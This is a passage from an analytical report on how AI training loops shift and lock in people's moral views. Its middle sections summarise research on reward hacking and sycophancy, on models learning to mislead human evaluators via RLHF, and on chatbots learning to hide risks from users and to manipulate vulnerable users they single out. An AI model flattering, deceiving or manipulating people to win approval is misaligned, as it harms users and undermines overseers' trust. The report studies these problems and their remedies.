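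The two models differ in where the AI starts. In theirs, the AI has no position of its own, and its first output is an average of what people believed before they heard from it. In the daughter's case, the AI starts at the developer's 80. Slow updating preserves the starting position in both models, so a developer who wants to revise slowly should begin with an AI that already fits the views of people who haven't used it.

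### How far people would follow an AI that stayed the same

In the original theory of performative prediction, the data depend only on the model now in use. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let them depend on the previous round's data too:

next d = Tr(d; θ)

Here d is the distribution of the data and Tr, the transition map, is the rule by which people respond. A stable pair is a model and a distribution such that the distribution stays the same under the model and no other model fits it better. Brown and colleagues prove that if ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, there is exactly one stable pair and retraining reaches it from any start. The constants β and γ are the same as in the original theorem, but ε now limits how strongly people's next answers respond to their previous answers as well as to the model. With squared error, ε must therefore be below one half,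 where the original theorem allowed anything below one.

This condition can't hold when people's views move. People's next view is (1 − λ)s + λa, so it responds to their old view with strength 1 − λ and to the AI with strength λ. Those two numbers add to 1, so they can't both be below one half. There is no single endpoint, since any number from 0 to 100 is stable once the AI and the people agree on it.

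An example that Brown and colleagues call geometric decay shows what this depends on. In each round, a share δ of the data comes from people's full response to the current model, D(θ), and the rest carries over from the round before:

next d = (1 − δ)d + δD(θ)

D(θ) is where people would end up if the developer left the same AI in place forever. The moving-view loop is the case in which δ equals λ and people would end up agreeing with the AI completely. If they would stop short of complete agreement, the AI's starting position eventually loses its influence. For example, if people would never go more than halfway from 40 to the AI's position, full revision removes 15% of the remaining distance to 40 each round, which brings the loop back to 40. So a developer would need to know whether many years with an unchanging AI would bring someone to share its view fully or only partly. Experiments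 that follow people for two weeks after a conversation can't show this.

Brown and colleagues also study a developer who waits until people have fully responded to a model before retraining it. When people's views move, this is the worst possible policy, because their views would reach 80 before the developer asked them anything. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to check whether people respond by a fixed rule.

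Farina and Perdomo extend their result on no-regret methods to data that depend on past models in any way. But they can then guarantee only the no-regret property itself, which a loop has whether it settles at 52 or at 80.

### When views partly recover

People probably return to their old view gradually. Suppose that between talking with the AI and sitting on the panel, they move a tenth of the way back to 40. The first conversations take them to 52, they move back to 50.8, and full revision puts the AI there too. In the next round the AI and the people already agree, so the conversations change nothing, and people move back a tenth of the remaining distance. After ten rounds, both are at about 44.2.

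The loop does return to 40, but it takes 24 rounds to get within one point, which is 24 years for a developer that revises its principles once a year. After the first round, the AI and the panel are never more than 1.1 points apart. That gap is too small to notice with 50 judges per case, so the developer would conclude that the loop had settled long before it had. The return is slower if people recover only after the panel has met, because the AI then lags behind them and pulls their views back toward its own. Each round then removes 7% of the remaining distance to 40 instead of 10%.

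Recovery also limits the effect of a developer weight. With κ at 0.1, people settle at 48.5 instead of 80, still well above the 41.6 they would reach if their own view never moved.

Nobody knows how quickly the shift fades. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, people lost roughly a quarter of it in two weeks. If they kept losing a quarter every two weeks, almost nothing would remain after a year, but the loss may also have stopped after the first quarter.

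### People who never had an earlier view

A judge can recover her earlier view only if she had one. Someone who first thought about reading a parent's email in a conversation with the AI has no 40 to return to. If she adopted the AI's answer, her λ is 1, and the endpoint formula gives a₀ at every revision rate.

Such people will make up a growing share of every panel. Suppose half of a panel formed its views before chatbots existed and tends to return to 40. The other half grew up when the AI and most adults agreed on 52, and tends to return to 52. The panel's average then recovers toward 46. Once the older half is gone, it recovers toward 52, and only verdicts recorded earlier would show that people used to say 40. Glickman and Sharot suggest that children may adopt an AI's biases more readily than adults because their knowledge is more malleable, but they tested only adults.

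### When people choose among the AI's outputs

A developer can average judges' ratings, which gives every judge some weight, or let people pick the outputs they like and train the next model on those. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out what happens under the second method if people's taste meanwhile drifts toward what the model shows them.

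In their model, an AI produces outputs of several kinds, and p(x) is the share of kind x. Each kind has a list of features, φ(x), which is an arrow of length 1. People's taste is another arrow, w, of length at most 1. The better a kind matches people's taste, the higher its reward r(x), which is the product w · φ(x) and lies between −1 and 1. Users see several outputs and pick one, with probabilities proportional to e^(τr), so a higher τ means choosier users. Each round then has two updates:

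next p(x) = (1 − η) p_ref(x) + η p(x) H(x)

next w = (1 − λ)w + λ × (average features of the new model's outputs)

H(x) is the factor by which users' picks raise or lower the share of kind x. If users choose from very many outputs, H(x) equals e^(τr(x)) divided by the average of e^(τr) over all outputs. A share η of the training data comes from users' picks, and the rest comes from a fixed collection of outside data, p_ref. The second equation describes the moving view again, where λ is the share by which taste moves toward the model (Wei and colleagues call it β).

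Without outside data, η is 1 and small advantages compound. Suppose two kinds each start at 50%, users' reward is 0.1 higher for one of them, and τ is 5. If users choose from very many outputs, each round multiplies the odds in favor of that kind by e^0.5, or about 1.65. After ten rounds the odds are about 148 to 1, even if nobody's taste has changed. A mixture can last only if people like everything in it equally. Wei and colleagues prove that for every kind, there is an equilibrium in which the AI produces only that kind and people's taste matches it exactly.

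Which kind of output wins depends on the starting conditions. The proof that a kind will take over covers fewer cases than the paper's summary, in which any kind with a "sufficient initial advantage" wins. If the kinds share no features, the proof applies only to a kind that already makes up more than seven eighths of the output, and only when people's taste is already close to it.

In the experiments, takeovers happened from starting points much further away. Wei and colleagues used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and frogs. In each round the generator made 10,000 pictures, a formula standing in for users selected 5,000, and the researchers trained the generator further on those. When the formula initially favored only airplanes, their share rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. Cats took over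 when the formula initially favored them instead.

The experiment involved no people, and it hardly tests moving preferences, because the taste started at its endpoint and moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output each round. Repeated selection by a nearly constant taste drove the takeovers, which happened in much the same way when Wei and colleagues tried other rates.

### What outside data can guarantee

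With enough outside data, there is only one equilibrium, and the loop reaches it from any start. The proof requires

η(L_p + 2L_w) < 1

where L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) limits how strongly the picked data respond to a change in the model, and L_w = 2τe^(4τ) does the same for a change in taste. At τ = 1, users pick a perfect match about 2.7 times as often as something unrelated to their taste, so they aren't especially choosy. L_p is then about 139 and L_w about 109, which puts the limit on η at 0.28%. More than 99.7% of the training data would have to come from outside.

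The formula is much stricter than necessary. If users picked at random, τ would be 0 and their picks would change nothing, so any amount of outside data would be enough, but the formula would still require η to be below one sixth. In the image experiments τ was 5, and at that value the guarantee holds only if η is below about one part in ten billion. Yet when Wei and colleagues set η to 0.1 and took the other 90% of the data from real photographs spread evenly over the classes, all ten classes stayed near 10%, whether users initially preferred airplanes or cats. A developer can't use the formula to decide how much outside data is enough and would have to find out by trial.

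Even a single endpoint isn't neutral, because whoever picks the outside data largely picks the endpoint. The smaller η is, the closer the equilibrium comes to those data. Wei and colleagues deliberately chose outside data to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% or more each, although users favored airplanes and pictures of those four classes were expensive to collect. They succeeded with two thirds of the training data coming from users' picks, at about a third less cost than with evenly spread photographs.

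Moral verdicts have no obvious default comparable to an even spread over ten classes of pictures. In the daughter's case, if the fixed part of the AI's position came from people who haven't used the AI, everyone would slowly return to 40. If it came from the developer's own examples, the same mechanism would move everyone toward 80.

The winner-take-all result carries over to moral principles only if the developer repeatedly trains on preferred answers. The participants in OpenAI's exercise chose among answers that an AI had written, but the company used their rankings to edit a text. Averaging ratings doesn't multiply an advantage the way repeated training does. Wei and colleagues also ran the loop with the language model GPT-2 on articles about sports, business, science and world news, and report that the results agree with the theory. But these categories differ by topic, so the experiment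 provides little evidence about positions that people would defend with reasons.

In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) retrained language models on their own outputs under simulated user feedback. Across three tasks, this retraining increased one of the two kinds of bias they measured and decreased the other. They simulated the feedback because companies don't share data on real users' preferences.

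### Lock-in

An agreement can last without being locked in. Lock-in means that one set of values has become dominant and the loop itself keeps it dominant. Suppose the AI and the people have settled at 52 when a wave of frauds against the elderly moves people to 62. The next panel answers 59, the AI follows, and both stay there. People keep 70% of their change of mind, so the loop dampens the change but doesn't undo it. With a developer weight, the loop would slowly pull them back. In the model by Wei and colleagues, once one kind of output has become dominant, the AI no longer offers anything else to choose.

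*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes another way a loop can entrench the view it has reached. In the paper's model, an AI and a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity from repeated noisy measurements. The AI combines the people's estimates with its own and reports the result. Each person treats that report as independent evidence, although it already includes what she told the AI. She becomes more certain and passes that certainty back to the AI, which counts it again.

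Whether double counting overwhelms new evidence depends on the number of people multiplied by the AI's trust in each person and by people's trust in the AI. Trust of 1 means accepting the other's stated certainty at face value. If the product is above 1, double counting multiplies confidence in every round, while new measurements add only a constant amount of evidence. Early errors then outweigh everything learned later, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, this happens when trust is slightly above 0.1 in both directions.

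Moral questions may have no true answer for the process to miss, but the mechanism would still let the first panels outweigh all later reflection. The threshold of 1 matters less if the developer averages the panelists' judgments. With 100 people, the AI's trust in each is then 1/100, so the product exceeds 1 only if people trust the AI more than themselves. The danger is greater if the developer treats the agreement of a thousand panelists as a thousand independent pieces of evidence.

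Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, which discussed four controversial claims with an "authority." On all four, the group's views converged near one end of the scale. The same model played both the group and the authority, so its own leanings may have determined which end.

Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a free website over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts typically were. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. If each new version of the AI passes on views it has learned from its users, the diversity of these concepts should start to fall faster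 when the website switches versions. Diversity did start to fall faster at all three switches they could test.

Other results are less clear. Over the whole year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to lower diversity after a switch, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

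The drops also have other possible explanations. A new version is better at some tasks, so people may bring it different ones, and they may divide their work between a cheap model and an expensive one. The GPT-4 data have a four-month gap. With only three switches, anything else that happened around those dates could have contributed to the drops, and Qiu and colleagues write that they aren't yet certain why the drops occur. What people type into a chatbot is a poor measure of what they believe. Someone who starts using it mainly for tax questions hasn't changed her moral views. The study gives reason to look for lock-in, but it doesn't show that users' values have converged, let alone that they can't diverge again.

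### How much of a shift becomes one's own view

Glickman and Sharot's experiments come closest to measuring how far people's own views move. By the last block of trials with faces, participants' first answers had moved about three quarters of the way from their earlier 49.9% to the network's 65%.

People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's did not become more biased. One reason is that the human answers, 55% of which were "more sad", had less bias to pick up. The label also mattered. When Glickman and Sharot presented the network's answers as a person's, or a person's as an AI's, the bias in the last block was about 55% in both cases, compared with 61% for the network under its true label. When a human answer differed from their own, people switched to it in 11% of cases if they knew it came from a person and in 32% if they thought it came from an AI. The label made little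 difference in the studies of moral advice, so people may have trusted the AI to judge faces because they expected it to be better at the task.

In a second task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by 25 points raised their own estimates by 2 points (8% of the overstatement) in the main experiment and by 5 points (20%) in a longer one. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large.

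The third task used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed White men. After viewing these pictures for 1.5 seconds each, people picked a White man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32% before. The choices of a control group that viewed abstract patterns didn't change significantly.

The share of the distance that people moved ranges from under a tenth to three quarters, depending on the task. It's hard to say where moral verdicts would fall in that range. The faces appeared for half a second and nobody had a settled opinion about them, whereas the surveys by Vaisey and Kiley suggest that most people's moral views are fairly stable over years. But the network only gave answers, while a chatbot can give reasons, which people may remember and repeat long after the conversation.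 Glickman and Sharot didn't test whether the changes lasted.

The endpoint depends heavily on how much of the shift in the verdict becomes part of people's own view. If all of it does, full revision ends at 52 in the daughter's case. If half of it does and never fades, the loop settles at 47.1, and if only a tenth does, at 41.6.

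## When training rewards the AI for moving the verdicts

So far in this report, the AI has influenced people only as a by-product of talking with them, but training can also reward influence directly. If a developer trains an AI to win approval, the AI can score better by giving answers people already agree with or by changing their views so that they approve of its answers.

In the daughter's case, suppose half of the judges think 20 and the other half 60, so their average own view is still 40. They give their verdicts after reading the AI's answer, and the AI loses one point out of 100 for every point between its position and a verdict. Its average reward is then

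reward = 100 − (1 − λ) × average distance between s and a

| What the AI does | AI's position | Average verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts and doesn't argue (λ = 0) | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Persuades (λ = 0.75) | 80 | 70 | 90 |
| Tells each judge what they already think | 20 or 60 | 40 | 100 |

The persuasive AI earns more than the adaptive one, although it starts twice as far from the judges' own views. The judges disagree with one another, so no single answer can earn more than 80 without persuasion, which can remove the disagreement.

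An AI at 80 needs a λ above 0.5 to beat the adaptive AI, and the experiments on moral advice suggest a λ of only 0.1 to 0.2 for one piece of advice. But a higher λ raises the reward at any position that some judges don't already share, so training on this reward keeps favoring more persuasive answers. Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is in the last row of the table and earns the highest reward if the AI can tell what each judge thinks.

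A revision loop doesn't have to create these incentives. The participants had already recorded their rankings when OpenAI's reasoning model selected changes to the Model Spec that improved agreement with them, so no change could affect the rankings. The incentive appears when a developer selects for the approval people give after hearing from the AI.

### An incentive that training can hide

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the problem in news recommendation systems. If a company scores such a system on how well it predicts clicks, the system can improve its score by predicting better or by making its audience's clicks easier to predict.

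The researchers tested this with a system that forecasts two random numbers, both zero on average. The best forecast is zero for both, but a forecast above 0.5 for one of them stops the other from varying in the next round, which makes later errors smaller. Under ordinary training, which used only the current error, the system never exploited this. The researchers then added a method that runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. With this extra selection, learners could end up exploiting the effect heavily, even though the measure of error was the same.

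A company adds a similar layer of selection if it releases several versions of a chatbot, compares their approval ratings months later and builds on the highest-rated one. It may pick the version that changed its users most, even if no single training step rewarded changing them.

### The missing term

Much of today's training uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict their choices. The developer then trains the AI to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In iterated RLHF, the developer repeats these steps with answers from the newest version of the AI. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyze this cycle in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, writing θ for the AI (the "policy") and φ for the reward model.

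1. The AI answers a set of prompts.
2. The developer collects preferences about those answers and fits the reward model to them. The best fit, φ*(θ), depends on θ because the AI produced the answers that people compared.
3. The developer adjusts θ to raise J(θ, φ), the average score minus a penalty for straying from the original model.

A change in the AI therefore affects its future score in two ways:

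total gradient = ∂J/∂θ + ∂J/∂φ × dφ*/dθ

The term ∂J/∂θ is the gain if the reward model stays fixed. The product after it, the steering term, accounts for how the new answers will change the reward model at the next retraining. Ordinary iterated training calculates only ∂J/∂θ.

Gauthier and colleagues show that including the steering term amounts to correcting the score of each answer. In a simplified version with squared error, the correction is

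−(r − U) × (sensitivity of r to training on this answer)

where r is the reward model's score and U is what the answer is really worth to people. Suppose a flattering answer scores 9 but is worth 5, and an honest one scores 7 but is worth 8. Ordinary training prefers the flattering answer. If the sensitivity, including a constant that sets the strength of the correction, is 0.5 for both, the corrected scores are 7 and 7.5, and the honest answer wins.

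Without the correction, training rewards high scores whether they reflect real worth or the reward model's errors, so the AI drifts toward answers that the reward model overrates. These are often of a kind that was rare in the reward model's training data. Retraining the reward model may correct those scores, but by then the AI has moved on to other overrated answers. Gauthier and colleagues call the result alignment collapse.

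Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization, adds the correction back. Since nobody knows U, the practical version estimates the reward model's error from how scores changed when the model was last retrained. If an answer's score fell, its earlier score was probably too high.

In a simulation with a known U, ordinary training approached the best answer and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. But the correction used the true U, and simpler changes also helped. A larger reward model largely eliminated the drift, and keeping all earlier training data let ordinary training get close to the best answer.

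The test on a language model is less convincing. Gauthier and colleagues trained a small Llama model, using a frozen copy as a stand-in for human judges, and had another model compare the answers to 817 questions about truthfulness. Excluding ties, the version that used the stand-in's true preferences beat ordinary training 63% of the time, and the practical version beat it 55% of the time. The practical version's advantage has a one-sided p-value of 0.029, which would be 0.057 two-sided, and each method had only one training run.

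### From a reward model to human judges

In this analysis, the AI steers a reward model while the human preferences behind it stay fixed. The split of the gradient also applies to people whose views respond to the AI, with their views in place of φ, but two of the conclusions don't carry over.

Without the steering term, the AI still has an incentive to persuade people. A judge reads the answer before rating it, so persuasion within that round counts in the ordinary term, as it did for the AI at 80. The steering term adds only the influence that lasts into later rounds.

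The remedy could also backfire. When people's preferences are fixed, looking ahead discourages overrated answers because retraining will lower their scores. But if months of conversation have made people more favorable to reading the father's email, retraining will raise the score of the permissive answer. Under the practical correction, a rising score is taken as a sign that the reward model had underrated the answer, so the answer would receive a bonus for having persuaded people. An AI trained with full foresight about its judges would aim for the performative optimum, which in the coin example meant pushing more of those judges to one side.

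### Why the convergence theorem may not apply

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) points out that iterated RLHF is a case of performative prediction. The reward model corresponds to the deployed model, and its data are the prompts and the answers of an AI optimized for that reward model. The reward model is performatively stable if optimizing the AI against it and then retraining it on the new answers produces the same reward model.

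The theorem by Perdomo and colleagues would guarantee steady convergence if small changes in the reward model changed the AI's answers only slightly. Wolf and colleagues note that this condition generally fails, because a slight change in the scores can completely change which answers are best. In their own settings, the penalty for straying from the original model had a weight of 0.0001, so for a fully optimized AI, raising one answer's score by 0.001 relative to another would multiply its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Real training stops well short of full optimization, but the AI's answers can still be far too sensitive to changes in the reward model for the theorem to apply.

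The feedback loop may still stabilize. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of training with a large, fixed reward model in place of human judges. The AI exploited errors in the trained reward model less with each round, though most methods improved little after the third. Pooling the preference data from all rounds worked best, which agrees with what Gauthier and colleagues found about keeping old data.

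With human judges, the two sensitivities multiply. In the daughter's case, ε equaled λ because the developer set the AI's position directly. If the developer instead adjusts a reward model, and each one-point change in the reward model moves the trained AI by five points, a λ of 0.25 gives an ε of 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, above the limit of 1.

### Evidence of flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model aimed to please users, including by validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the primary reward signal.

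*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training enlarges a small bias in people's ratings. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(kr), where r is the answer's reward and k is the strength of the training, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose an AI agrees with a user's mistake half the time, and the reward model scores agreement 0.2 higher than correction. After training, the AI agrees 55% of the time at k = 1 and 88% at k = 10.

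Shapira and colleagues tested how common such biases are, using factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and public reward models scored the replies. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets, sycophancy rose on these questions and fell on the others. Whether approval training produces flattery therefore depends on what the raters reward.

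Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, though they haven't tested this. If they're right, a panel that judges cases written by others is a safer source of feedback than ordinary users.

It's unclear how much sycophancy comes from feedback training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work found it in models before this training, but that the result did not replicate on OpenAI's base models. The paper also cites tests on moral conflicts, in which models affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of cases. Such an AI would support the daughter if she asked and her father if he did. A developer would have no single position to measure, and the AI may make both daughter and father surer of the views they already held.

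### Evidence of persuasion and manipulation

The clearest evidence that training a model for approval can mislead human judges comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 35 people checked a model's answers to questions about long texts, with three minutes for each. After RLHF with a reward model based on chatbot users' preferences, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 47% of the wrong answers before training and 70% after.

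Without being instructed to mislead anyone, the model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to give consistent but false arguments. The model was small, and the time limit probably made people easier to mislead. But moral cases have no answer key, so the same training would seem only to make the AI and its judges agree more.

An AI can also learn to manipulate only a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it gave better ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks. In another setting, only 2% of users would reward the chatbot for encouraging their harmful impulses. It learned to recognize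 these users from their background details and encourage those impulses, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

The simulated users were built to reward such behavior, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users would reward it. Targeting a small share of a panel would barely raise the average λ. If λ is 0.9 for 2% of the panel and 0.1 for the rest, the average is 0.116. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety training barely helped, and using another model to filter out problematic conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

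### Reducing the incentive

A developer can change what people know when they give feedback. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that much feedback depends on a prediction of how the advice will turn out, and that the AI can distort this prediction. So they show evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. In tests on shopping, restaurant and course advice, this produced better-aligned models than ordinary RLHF. The method might help a judge who approves of reading the email because the AI has played down the chance that the father will find out, but it wouldn't help if the AI had changed how much she values his privacy.

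Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever the AI agrees with a false belief, just enough to keep agreement at its level before feedback training. In the example with a bias of 0.2, the deduction would be 0.2 and agreement would return to 50%. This baseline is easy to measure, but the method also requires a list of false beliefs, and nobody has one for moral views.

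Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, penalize changes in people's preferences directly. They first train a model on past choices to predict how a new recommender would change its users. They then train the recommender on the sum of three scores, which measure how well its recommendations suit users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. In a simulation, the results were:

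| | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| With penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced the score on current preferences by about 30%, but the recommendations also suited users' initial preferences. These results come from training that had direct access to the simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues trained with the learned model of users instead, the penalty still worked, but the learned model overestimated the scores. It gave the unpenalized recommender a total of 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. It still ranked the two recommenders correctly, so it may be better for comparing versions of an AI than for deciding whether one is safe.

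In the daughter's case, the persuasive AI moved the average verdict by 30 points and earned 10 more points of reward than the adaptive one. A penalty of more than a third of a point for each point of movement would outweigh that gain. But setting the penalty correctly requires knowing what the verdicts would have been without the AI. If a wave of frauds would have moved the average from 40 to 62 anyway, a penalty measured from 40 would penalize the AI for a change it didn't cause. It would also encourage the AI to influence people, because the AI could reduce the penalty by talking them back toward 40.

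Although random recommendations can roughly stand in for having no recommender, giving people random moral advice doesn't show how they would judge without an adviser. People who don't use the AI would be a better comparison group, although they may differ from users in other ways and will hear the AI's views from friends who use it.

Even with the right baseline, a penalty applies to all influence alike, so an AI that knows how such frauds work could score better by not telling the daughter. Krueger and colleagues generally prefer giving a system no incentive to change people's preferences over giving it an incentive to preserve them, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

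## Deciding which changes of mind count as the AI's doing

Suppose one judge's view of reading the father's email moved from 40 to 52 after she talked with the AI. The AI may have told her something true that she hadn't known, such as how fast swindlers can empty an account. It may have just given her its answer, and she took its word for it. Or it may have exaggerated the danger and never mentioned how betrayed the father would feel. The developer records 52 in every case, even though few people would object to her learning about swindlers or defend the exaggeration.

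A value is induced if people would not hold it, or express it in their verdicts, without the AI's influence. By that definition all 12 points are induced, however the AI brought them about, and a comparison with people who don't use the AI could in principle measure them. Whether the developer should correct for them depends instead on which view the principles ought to fit: the one people held before any contact with AI, the one they hold now, the one they would reach after informed reflection, or one they reached by a process they would endorse.

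### The view before any contact with AI

The AI can't have influenced this view, and a developer who recorded it in time can look it up. But the record also preserves whatever was wrong with the view. Suppose the judge said 40 partly because she thought a daughter has no business in her father's finances, and she would have said 50 about a son. If talking with the AI made her notice this and drop the distinction, a developer who still uses the 40 is relying on a prejudice she has given up.

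In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) cite two philosophers to argue against freezing people's values. L. A. Paul argues that some experiences transform what people know and care about, so anchoring people to their current values may keep them from such experiences. Richard Pettigrew thinks a person choosing rationally should weigh the values of her past, present and future selves together. Weighting the judge's 40 and 52 equally would give 46. Her future selves are harder to include, because the AI may still be influencing what they will think.

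Tomašev and colleagues also model the cost of freezing. Each person in their model has an AI assistant that estimates her values and pulls her toward that estimate, while changing circumstances alter which values would serve her best. If those best values move steadily by *m* points per round, and one leaves out random changes and the influence of other people, their equations imply that she trails behind by

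lag = (m / w) × (1 + p / u)

where *w* is how quickly she learns from experience, *p* is the strength of the assistant's pull, and *u* is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate. With m = 2 and w = 0.2, a person without an assistant trails by 10 points. If p is 0.3, she trails by 15 points when u is 0.6 and by 40 when u is 0.1. An assistant that never updated would leave her further behind every round. The model assumes that each set of circumstances has a best set of values, which many people would dispute for moral questions. But even someone who rejects that assumption may want a judge to be able to learn from experience.

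### The view people hold now

An ordinary revision loop uses the newest verdicts, so it fits the principles to 52. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) makes the classic objection to relying on current preferences. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. A utilitarian who goes by the fox's preferences must conclude that the fox loses nothing by going without them. Elster asks why justice should be measured by how well wants are satisfied when the process that shaped those wants may have preempted the choice. He calls such wants adaptive preferences.

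The father could develop one. If his children read his email whatever he says, he may stop minding, and he might then rate their doing so 80 on a panel. If AI assistants make it easy for families to read each other's mail, many parents could adapt in the same way without an AI ever arguing with them about it.

According to the preface to the book's 2016 edition, Elster also holds that satisfying preferences gives no guidance if preferences adapt without limit, since they will then fit whatever we do. A revision loop has the same defect if people's own views move fully with the AI, because the loop can then settle at any number.

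The fox in the sour grapes fable is escaping the discomfort of wanting what he can't have, and a judge who accepts an AI's answer isn't quite like him. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* treats sour grapes as only one form of adaptation. Martha Nussbaum described another in Jayamma, a brick kiln worker in India who earned less than the men for heavier work and didn't complain, because she had never known anything else. Nussbaum concluded that preferences can't be the only test of justice, and drew up a list of things every person should be able to do and be.

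A developer could follow Nussbaum by writing some protections into the principles whatever the panel says, such as a competent adult's control over his letters. That would stop an adapted panel from voting away the father's privacy. But it also adds a developer weight, which can eventually move everyone to the developer's position if people's own views move. People would have to trust the developer's list more than their own verdicts.

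### The view after informed reflection

Twenty years before *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls tried to specify which judgments are fit to test a moral principle. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he asks for judges of at least normal intelligence who know the relevant facts, are willing to reconsider, try to allow for their own biases, and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. Their judgments must then meet seven conditions:

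1. The judge won't suffer for deciding one way or the other.
2. She has nothing to gain personally.
3. The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one that isn't especially difficult.
4. She has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to speak.
5. She feels certain.
6. Competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases the same way.
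7. She doesn't reach her answer by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles.

Panels in a revision loop fail the third condition by design, because the cases they judge are usually invented and deliberately hard. The sixth condition can mislead a developer, because an AI that moved everyone's judgments to 52 would make those judgments look more stable.

Rawls added the seventh condition to avoid circular reasoning. He wrote that "we cannot test a principle honestly" with judgments that people made by applying it. But he excluded only judgments in which people consciously applied the principle, as far as introspection can detect. A judge who learned the principle about protecting vulnerable relatives by talking to a chatbot, then forgot where she got it, would still meet the condition.

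Rawls also thought the causes of people's judgments were irrelevant to his method, whether those causes were moral intuition or emotions with psychological and social origins. That is reasonable if the causes have nothing to do with the principle being tested. In a revision loop, the principle is one of the causes, so the test can still be circular even if no one consciously applies the principle.

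Even if a developer drew up better conditions, nobody could observe what a judge would conclude after full reflection. A panel can get more facts and more time, but nobody can tell when a judge has thought enough, and two people who meet the arguments in different orders might reach different conclusions. If the AI prepares the briefing that supplies those facts, it also influences the judge's informed view.

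### A process the person would endorse

A developer could instead ask how the judge got to 52. Before talking with the AI, the judge might say that she is happy to change her mind because of facts she can check or a contradiction in her own views, but not because of flattery or repetition. By her own standard, she could fairly reach 52 by learning how swindlers work, but not by believing an exaggeration.

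This also explains what is wrong with the fox's belief. He could hardly go on believing the grapes are sour if he knew he believed it only because they hang too high. A person who deliberately trains herself to want less, by contrast, knows why she wants less. People often don't notice the influence of AI advice, as the trolley experiment of December 2022 showed, so much of that influence would fail such a test.

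It is hard to decide when to ask the judge whether she endorses the process. If the developer asks afterwards, the AI may have influenced her answer, because someone who has come to trust a chatbot will probably approve of having listened to it. To check her endorsement, the developer would need a fair process for forming views about processes, then another for checking that one, and so on. Asking beforehand avoids this regress but again relies on an old view. That does less harm here, since people who disagree about the father's email may still agree that it is wrong to win the argument by lying.

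### Do people follow reasons or recommendations?

Deference means adopting a judgment because an adviser gave it, without weighing the reasons. It is usually harmless in physics, where most people have to take an expert's word. In ethics, it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend or a priest says so. The philosopher Alison Hills argues that people who defer may have the right answer but lack moral understanding, because they can't explain why it is right or work out a similar case. Other writers defend deferring to an adviser who judges better than they do. A developer can't use that defense here, because it assumes that the AI's principles are already good, which is what the panel is supposed to test.

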